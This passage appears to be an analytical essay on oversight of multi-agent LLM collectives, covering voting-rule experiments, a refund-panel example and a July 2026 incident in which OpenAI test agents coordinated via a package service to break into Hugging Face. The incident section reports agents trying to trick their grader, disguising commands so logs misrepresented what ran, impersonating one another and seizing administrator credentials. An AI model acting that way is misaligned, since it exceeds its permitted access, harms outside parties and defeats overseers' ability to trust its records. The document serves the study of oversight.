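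*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies a related task, in which a procedure assigns agents to places based on their reported preferences. Agents mostly told the truth under two procedures, deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship. They misreported under two others, which do not guarantee that honesty is the best policy. Under one of these, EADA, misreporting often left them worse off. So some agents respond to the rule, but not always competently. Moen's prediction that strategic members cancel out a change of rule assumes that they are good at acting strategically.

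### Copies that vote alike

Changing the rule also has no effect when the members never disagree. If all five agents always vote alike, and each votes yes with probability 0.6, every threshold from one to five gives a yes verdict with probability 0.6, because there are always either five yes votes or none. The discursive dilemma cannot arise either, since three consistent agents that agree on everything have a consistent majority.

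Li and Hai model the cases in between. Agent *i* has a score

*Z*_i = √*ρ* *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ε*_i,

where *W* is common to all agents, *ε*_i is peculiar to one agent, and both are independent standard normal variables. The agent votes yes if its score is below a cutoff that gives the right overall rate of yes votes. The correlation *ρ* measures how much of the score is shared. The threshold affects only what happens to the agents' individual parts, and as *ρ* approaches 1, every threshold gives the same result as a single agent.

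In this model, five agents that each vote yes with probability 0.4 and have a *ρ* of 0.6 reach a yes verdict with probability 0.382 under a threshold of three and 0.527 under a threshold of two. Lowering the threshold adds 0.145 to the probability of a yes verdict, less than half of what it adds when the agents vote independently.

A *ρ* of 0.6 is realistic for a mixed panel. Li and Hai collected yes-or-no judgements from 28 language models. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on cases that deserved approval and 0.60 on cases that did not. When they sampled the same model several times, the median correlation between samples was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and taking a vote across three samples hardly reduced errors. These figures exclude pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, because no correlation can be estimated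 for them.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also measured samples of a single model and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. The paper converts a correlation into an effective number of independent votes,

*N*_eff = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

which for five agents gives 1.6 votes at the lower figure and 1.02 at the higher one.

Using different models reduces the problem without removing it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The paper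 attributes this shortfall to shared errors, but a majority vote can also score below its best member because the other members are weaker, so the 87 per cent figure is better evidence of shared errors.

### Experiments with different rules

To isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, an experimenter should apply different rules to the same votes. Li and Hai did this with 174,384 votes on whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution or a program was correct, and whether an answer was true. They measured a panel's loss as the share of good cases it rejected plus *κ* times the share of bad cases it accepted, with *κ* ranging from 0.25 to 4. They chose thresholds using half of the items and tested them on the other half.

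The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under majority voting. Choosing the threshold to suit *κ* while assuming that members err independently reduced it to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it further to 50.77, about 16 per cent below majority voting. The votes had already been cast, so this improvement came entirely from the rule. The model also implies that a higher threshold is not always safer, because unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote if members err together more on bad cases than on good ones.

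Experiments in which the agents talk before deciding are harder to interpret. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven decision rules for groups of three agents running Llama 3. Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. Under the three consensus rules, the discussion ended as soon as enough agents agreed. The smaller model did better with voting on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 percentage points on average, and better with consensus on knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points. The averages for the reasoning tasks, which leave out approval voting, show how much depends on the model:

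| Task | Voting, 8B model | Consensus, 8B model | Voting, 70B model | Consensus, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The largest gap, on the murder mysteries, vanished with the larger model. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute this to the larger model following the prompt under the consensus rules, which the smaller one did not do. With the larger model, the average advantage of voting on reasoning tasks shrank to 4.4 points, and the average advantage of consensus on knowledge tasks shrank to 0.7 points.

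When Kaesberg and colleagues changed the decision rule, which they describe as the only thing they varied, they also changed how long the agents talked. Voting groups took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus groups took 1.42. The agents also answered different questions, such as whether they agreed with the previous message or which solution they preferred. Their states probably differed too, so the change of rule was fat-handed. The problem is likely common, since the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that agents deliberate until they all agree in 20.6 per cent of cases.

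Approval voting, in which agents can approve as many answers as they like, failed for a different reason. On one knowledge test it produced no decision in 59 per cent of cases, because the agents tended to approve every answer, which caused ties. Whether an aggregation rule works can therefore depend on how selective the agents are.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, instead kept majority voting and varied whether five copies of a model debated first. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent over seven tests, a vote without debate 76.9 per cent, and the best form of debate 73.8 per cent. They conclude that most of the benefit attributed to debate comes from the vote. Much of the vote's lead over debate comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote without debate scored 99 per cent. Without that test, voting alone and the best form of debate both score about 73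 per cent, and a single agent scores 70.5 per cent.

There are many ways to get a sum wrong, which probably explains why the arithmetic result holds even though samples of one model are near-clones. Wrong answers scatter, so the right one can win without much support. In a yes-or-no vote there is only one wrong answer, so all mistaken agents vote for the same one. The panel that votes on payments has this disadvantage.

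In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) studied agents designed to disagree. Four tutors each proposed a reply to a simulated student, then voted on the proposals without knowing who had written them. One tutor's role was to prompt students to reflect on their own reasoning. Its proposals won 48 per cent of the time when each voter had 25 points to distribute, 40 per cent when each had one vote, and 19 per cent when voters ranked the proposals. Qiu and Gill ran each rule separately instead of recounting one set of votes, so some of the difference may come from the ballots or the conversations. A fixed order of priority also settled persistent ties, which occurred in 3 to 14 per cent of votes.

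In some systems nobody has chosen an aggregation rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) asked language models to make a recommendation for a group whose members wanted different things. When the instructions did not specify a rule, the recommendations in one experiment matched a particular rule in 95.5 per cent of cases for a GPT model, 59.2 per cent for Qwen and 43.9 per cent for Claude. When the instructions specified one, all three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. If an operator leaves the rule unstated and later replaces the model that combines the members' views, the rule may therefore change without the operator noticing.

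## Where oversight of an AI collective should aim

The overseer of the five voting agents may need to cut payments today, regardless of what philosophers conclude about the verdict. Suppose "Lean towards yes" is still in the shared prompt, each agent votes yes with probability 0.6, and the system approves too many refunds. The overseer could replace a member, restore the old prompt, require more votes, or block the group's output with a gate between the verdict and the executor. If the agents lean towards yes because of an entry in the common memory instead, deleting that entry before they read it has the same effect as restoring the prompt.

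### What each change reaches

The figures below assume that the agents vote independently and that each yes vote leads to a stray call with probability 0.1:

| Change | Chance that the executor pays | Expected stray calls | All calls to the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.30 | 0.983 |
| Replace one agent with one that votes yes with probability 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.25 | 0.760 |
| Require four yes votes | 0.337 | 0.30 | 0.637 |
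| Restore the old prompt, so that each agent votes yes with probability 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.20 | 0.517 |
| Block the output | 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

Requiring four votes and restoring the old prompt reduce the executor's payments by nearly the same amount. But restoring the prompt also cuts stray calls by a third, while requiring four votes leaves them at 0.30. Blocking the output stops the executor completely but also leaves stray calls at 0.30, and at least one agent still calls the payment service on about 27 per cent of requests.

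A precise group-level change thus does not alter the members' own side effects. The threshold is therefore better for an experiment, but an overseer who wants fewer calls of both kinds may do better with the prompt, because it also acts through a side path.

If the overseer also removes the agents' own access to the payment service, only the executor's payments remain, and requiring four votes is almost as good as restoring the prompt.

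Replacing one agent has a small effect in the table because it changes only one vote. Replacing two agents in the same way gives a payment rate of 0.301 and 0.20 stray calls, about the same as restoring the prompt. The effect also depends on which agent the overseer replaces. If only the fifth agent can reach the payment service, the expected number of stray calls starts at 0.06. Replacing that agent cuts it to 0.01, while replacing any other agent leaves it at 0.06. The executor's payment rate falls to 0.510 in both cases.

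If the five agents always vote alike, replacing one of them or changing the threshold is useless, and only changing the prompt or the gate still works.

The table also assumes that agents do not react to the change. Some might look for another way to complete the payment once the gate is shut. If each yes vote then led to a stray call with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the expected number of stray calls would be 5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the payment service would receive almost as many calls as before the gate was shut. An overseer who watched only the gate would miss these calls and conclude that the intervention had fully worked.

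### Designing the group or changing its members

List and Pettit's theory favours intervening on the group, since it implies that a designer can change a group's attitudes by reorganising how it makes decisions. In *Group Agency*, they also argue that a suitably organised group can be responsible for what it does, alongside its members.

Moen writes that List and Pettit require an agent to meet three kinds of standard. Its attitudes must be consistent with one another, its beliefs must reliably fit the evidence, and somebody must be able to act on its behalf. These would make a reasonable checklist for the payment panel. The aggregation rule affects consistency, the common memory affects how well the panel's beliefs fit the evidence, and the executor acts for the panel. An agent that calls the payment service without waiting for a verdict acts outside this arrangement, and improving the aggregation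 rule will not stop it.

Moen's view suggests that oversight should aim at the members, since he thinks their preferences and strategic voting determine what a group does. He writes about people, whose preferences an organisation mostly has to accept. A developer of AI agents can change their model, instructions and training rewards, so this approach may be easier with them than with people.

Moen also discusses a special case in which it is clear whose view to change. If one can line up the members so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, the majority's view matches the middle member's. Suppose five agents will approve refunds of up to 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 dollars, so the majority approves anything up to 100 dollars. Lowering the most generous agent's limit from 500 to 150 doesn't change the group's limit, but lowering the middle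 agent's limit to 60 lowers the group's limit to 60. List and Pettit doubt that members often line up this neatly, even after discussion.

Others want to work at both levels. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building systems out of deliberately limited agents, each with a narrow task, a fixed budget and restricted access to tools and data. The designer would also specify what the agents may send one another, keep audit trails, and choose institutions such as voting rules or reputation systems to coordinate them. They insist on limiting the agent that assigns the work too, because otherwise one component would again have enough information and power to control everything.

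One of their examples is an office assistant. If a single agent can access private data, read untrusted web pages and freely send messages outside the company, instructions on a malicious web page could cause it to leak the data, so no agent should have all three powers. Dividing them among three agents helps only if the agents cannot pass along whatever they receive, because otherwise the group still has all three. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly warn that agents might combine individually harmless capabilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

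Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that limited agents would provide less general capability for the same computing power. They also expect familiar governance problems, including collusion and participants who pose as several people. Their paper is a position paper that draws on organisms, firms and markets as precedents. For the payment panel, the figures in the table are already a reason to work at both levels.

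The interaction between the two levels is harder to describe once a group has goals of its own. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. It calls for one that represents both levels as the same kind of thing and can describe conflicts between them, such as a group gaining agency at its members' expense. A model in which agents' votes produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' framework seems to meet the first requirement, since it defines an agent the same way for members and groups, but it is less clear that it could describe a group gradually taking control away from its members.

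### How a few members can move a population

Each of the five agents affects the verdict through one vote, so replacing one reduces payments by about a quarter. Members that learn from one another may have far more influence. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) measured this influence with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*.

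Most of the populations consisted of 24 copies of one language model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a short list of letters. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its last five games. The prompt did not mention a larger population or any reward for agreement across it.

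Ashery and colleagues tested populations of four models, and all four settled on a shared name, three of them by the fifteenth round. They then started new populations in which every agent already used the same name, and introduced agents that always used a different one. With enough of these committed agents, the rest of the population switched. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 70B, which was a single agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2 70B.

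The share of committed agents needed to displace a name also depended on the name. It was larger for names that fresh populations tended to settle on. With Llama 3.1 70B, populations abandoned the weaker of two names without any committed agents.

The models are not quite comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three games in this experiment and the others remembered five. A shorter memory probably makes an old habit easier to displace. But the range across models is wide enough that an overseer should not assume a population is safe as long as only a few members are compromised. To find out how many compromised members a population can tolerate, the overseer has to test the model in use, preferably on the convention that matters. An overseer who restores a good convention by adding a few committed agents should also expect that an attacker could reverse it the same way.

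The study also bears on whether testing members individually is enough. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, not significantly different from half, yet populations of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M. The bias appeared once agents had some history. For example, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases. When the two letters were swapped throughout that history, the agent chose Q in only 45.1 per cent of cases. Averaged over the possible histories, the probability of choosing M had risen to 56.3 per cent by the third game.

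Ashery and colleagues conclude that researchers must also test alignment at the group level. An individualist could correctly reply that the team found the source of the bias by giving one agent different histories, which tests a member. But such a test has to cover many more cases than the usual test of one agent. With two names, each game has four possible outcomes for an agent, so a full memory of five games can hold any of 4⁵ = 1,024 histories. The tester must also work out which histories are common in a population, and running the population may be simpler.

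The results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Letters are also an easy case, since no agent has a reason to prefer one over another. Agents with a task to complete or a rule to follow might resist a committed minority for longer. Pairing agents at random also lets every committed agent reach the whole population, which a designer could prevent by restricting which agents talk to each other.

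### Whether a fix survives new members

Baumgartner objects that no experiment can distinguish a causally active verdict from an idle one. This does not affect the choice among these changes, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to make the group liable on the grounds that it causes something beyond what its members and their organisation cause.

An experiment can, however, show whether a fix survives a change of members. Suppose the overseer requires four votes and the developer later updates the underlying model, so that each agent now votes yes with probability 0.8. The threshold is still in the code, but the executor pays on 73.7 per cent of requests, more than the 68.3 per cent that prompted the fix. If the overseer had instead replaced one agent with a stricter one, an update to all five agents would remove the strict agent, and the payment rate would be 94.2 per cent. A shut gate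 still stops the executor whatever the members do, although expected stray calls rise to 0.40.

A new model may respond differently to the same words, so the effect of restoring the old prompt is difficult to predict and the overseer has to measure it. About two dozen requests under each model are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 33.7 to 73.7 per cent, so the overseer has little excuse for not checking after an update.

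Replacing members of the collective can indicate where oversight should aim. If a problem disappears when the overseer replaces one member, that member was probably the source. If it persists after the overseer replaces them all, the source may be the prompt, the memory, the rule, the requests or the underlying model. The overseer can check the model by swapping in a different one.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

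In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts.

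OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. Some agents found they could leave messages for others in a shared service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

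The agents wanted to trick the program that graded them. They wrongly believed it would check how they had solved their tasks, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. After one agent found a way to read files there, participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents active on the board to over 90 per cent.

The agents held no vote and had no aggregation rule, but some became coordinators. METR estimates that one coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

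Individual motives could explain much of this. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the grading program, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications carefully. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". An overseer who looked only at what each agent stood to gain would still have to explain why so many shared results that did not benefit them.

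### Two accidental interventions

Two events during the incident resemble unplanned tests of possible targets for oversight. On 6 July, before the main attack, OpenAI replaced the package service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages that earlier agents had left. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and new agents were communicating through the service again by the next afternoon. The agent that founded the main board that night did not know that others had started one about five hours earlier.

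Erasing the common memory and starting with new agents did not end the practice. The new agents still had a shared service and impossible tasks, and they may also have brought a tendency to look for such channels. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents had been leaving one another notes through the service during training since May. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unclear how much of it came from the models and how much from the test.

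The other event was a sudden loss of members early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because of some outside process. They included all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity on the board then fell sharply. But the change was very fat-handed, because it removed coordinators and ordinary participants together. The attack had also produced little by then that helped with the grading program. Some of the remaining agents returned to the package service and obtained administrator credentials for it by 13 July.

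New members could also learn practices from the board. After several cases of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A later group rediscovered the board and adopted the same method. So erasing a shared memory may be worthwhile even if new agents can build another from scratch, because it removes what they would otherwise learn from it.

### Monitoring channels as well as members

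The incident suggests that an overseer should monitor the channels between agents as well as the agents. Heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage of the package service on 4 July, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation the next day. The sign of trouble was the total load on a shared service, which no single agent's transcript would have shown. Many messages were offers of help or requests for notes, and might have looked harmless one at a time.

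Records from members can also be false. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR reviewed, agents had disguised actions so that the record showed one command while another ran. METR found only small tests of this technique but could not rule out more extensive use. On the board, any agent could post under another's name. An investigator who has both kinds of record can check one against the other. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant posts.

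However, monitoring one channel is not enough. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication through the package service, but agents also used other parts of that service and sites outside it. If OpenAI had closed the main board during the attack, the agents might have moved their discussion elsewhere.

Nobody reran the test with the board closed or with the coordinators or impossible tasks removed, so we cannot tell from the incident which change would have prevented the attack. METR could not run new experiments on the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. The transcripts were too long for its staff to read in full, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was also behind most of the other agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was analysing.

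TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* lists the measures OpenAI announced, including tighter limits on internet access, more isolated test environments, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and faster decisions to pause activity after a security alert. Isolation closes channels between agents, monitoring of reasoning covers agents one at a time, and a pause resembles the gate on the group's output. The mixture is sensible, but a pause prevents agents from acting on their own only if it also covers their tools.

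The shared tasks were another possible target. *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Xakep, reports OpenAI's finding that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These 22 per cent of tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the discussion on the board. Like a shared prompt, a set of impossible tasks can push many agents in the same direction without contact between them. Removing those tasks might have prevented much of the activity, but agents on solvable tasks could still have found the board and joined in.

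### The model or the system as the unit

ExploitGym gave each agent its own task and scored it separately. This is a reasonable way to measure what one agent can do, but nobody could tell from the individual scores that hundreds of agents had worked together. If the agents had tricked the grading program, each would just have appeared more capable.

Investigators have begun to ask about both individual agents and the group. The seven questions that METR agreed with OpenAI covered which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether different instances collaborated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader METR proposal for investigators to also ask whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. Investigators could not answer that question for a group by testing one copy of the model,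 because a fix that works on an isolated agent may fail once agents can communicate.

The European Union's AI Act covers both models and systems. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and sets separate requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses. Its definition of an AI system does not specify how many models or agents a system may contain, so a panel of five agents and a vote counter could qualify as one system. The 1,200 agents are harder to classify, even setting aside the Act's exemptions for research and testing, because OpenAI designed them to work separately and they became something like a single system only after they found the message board.
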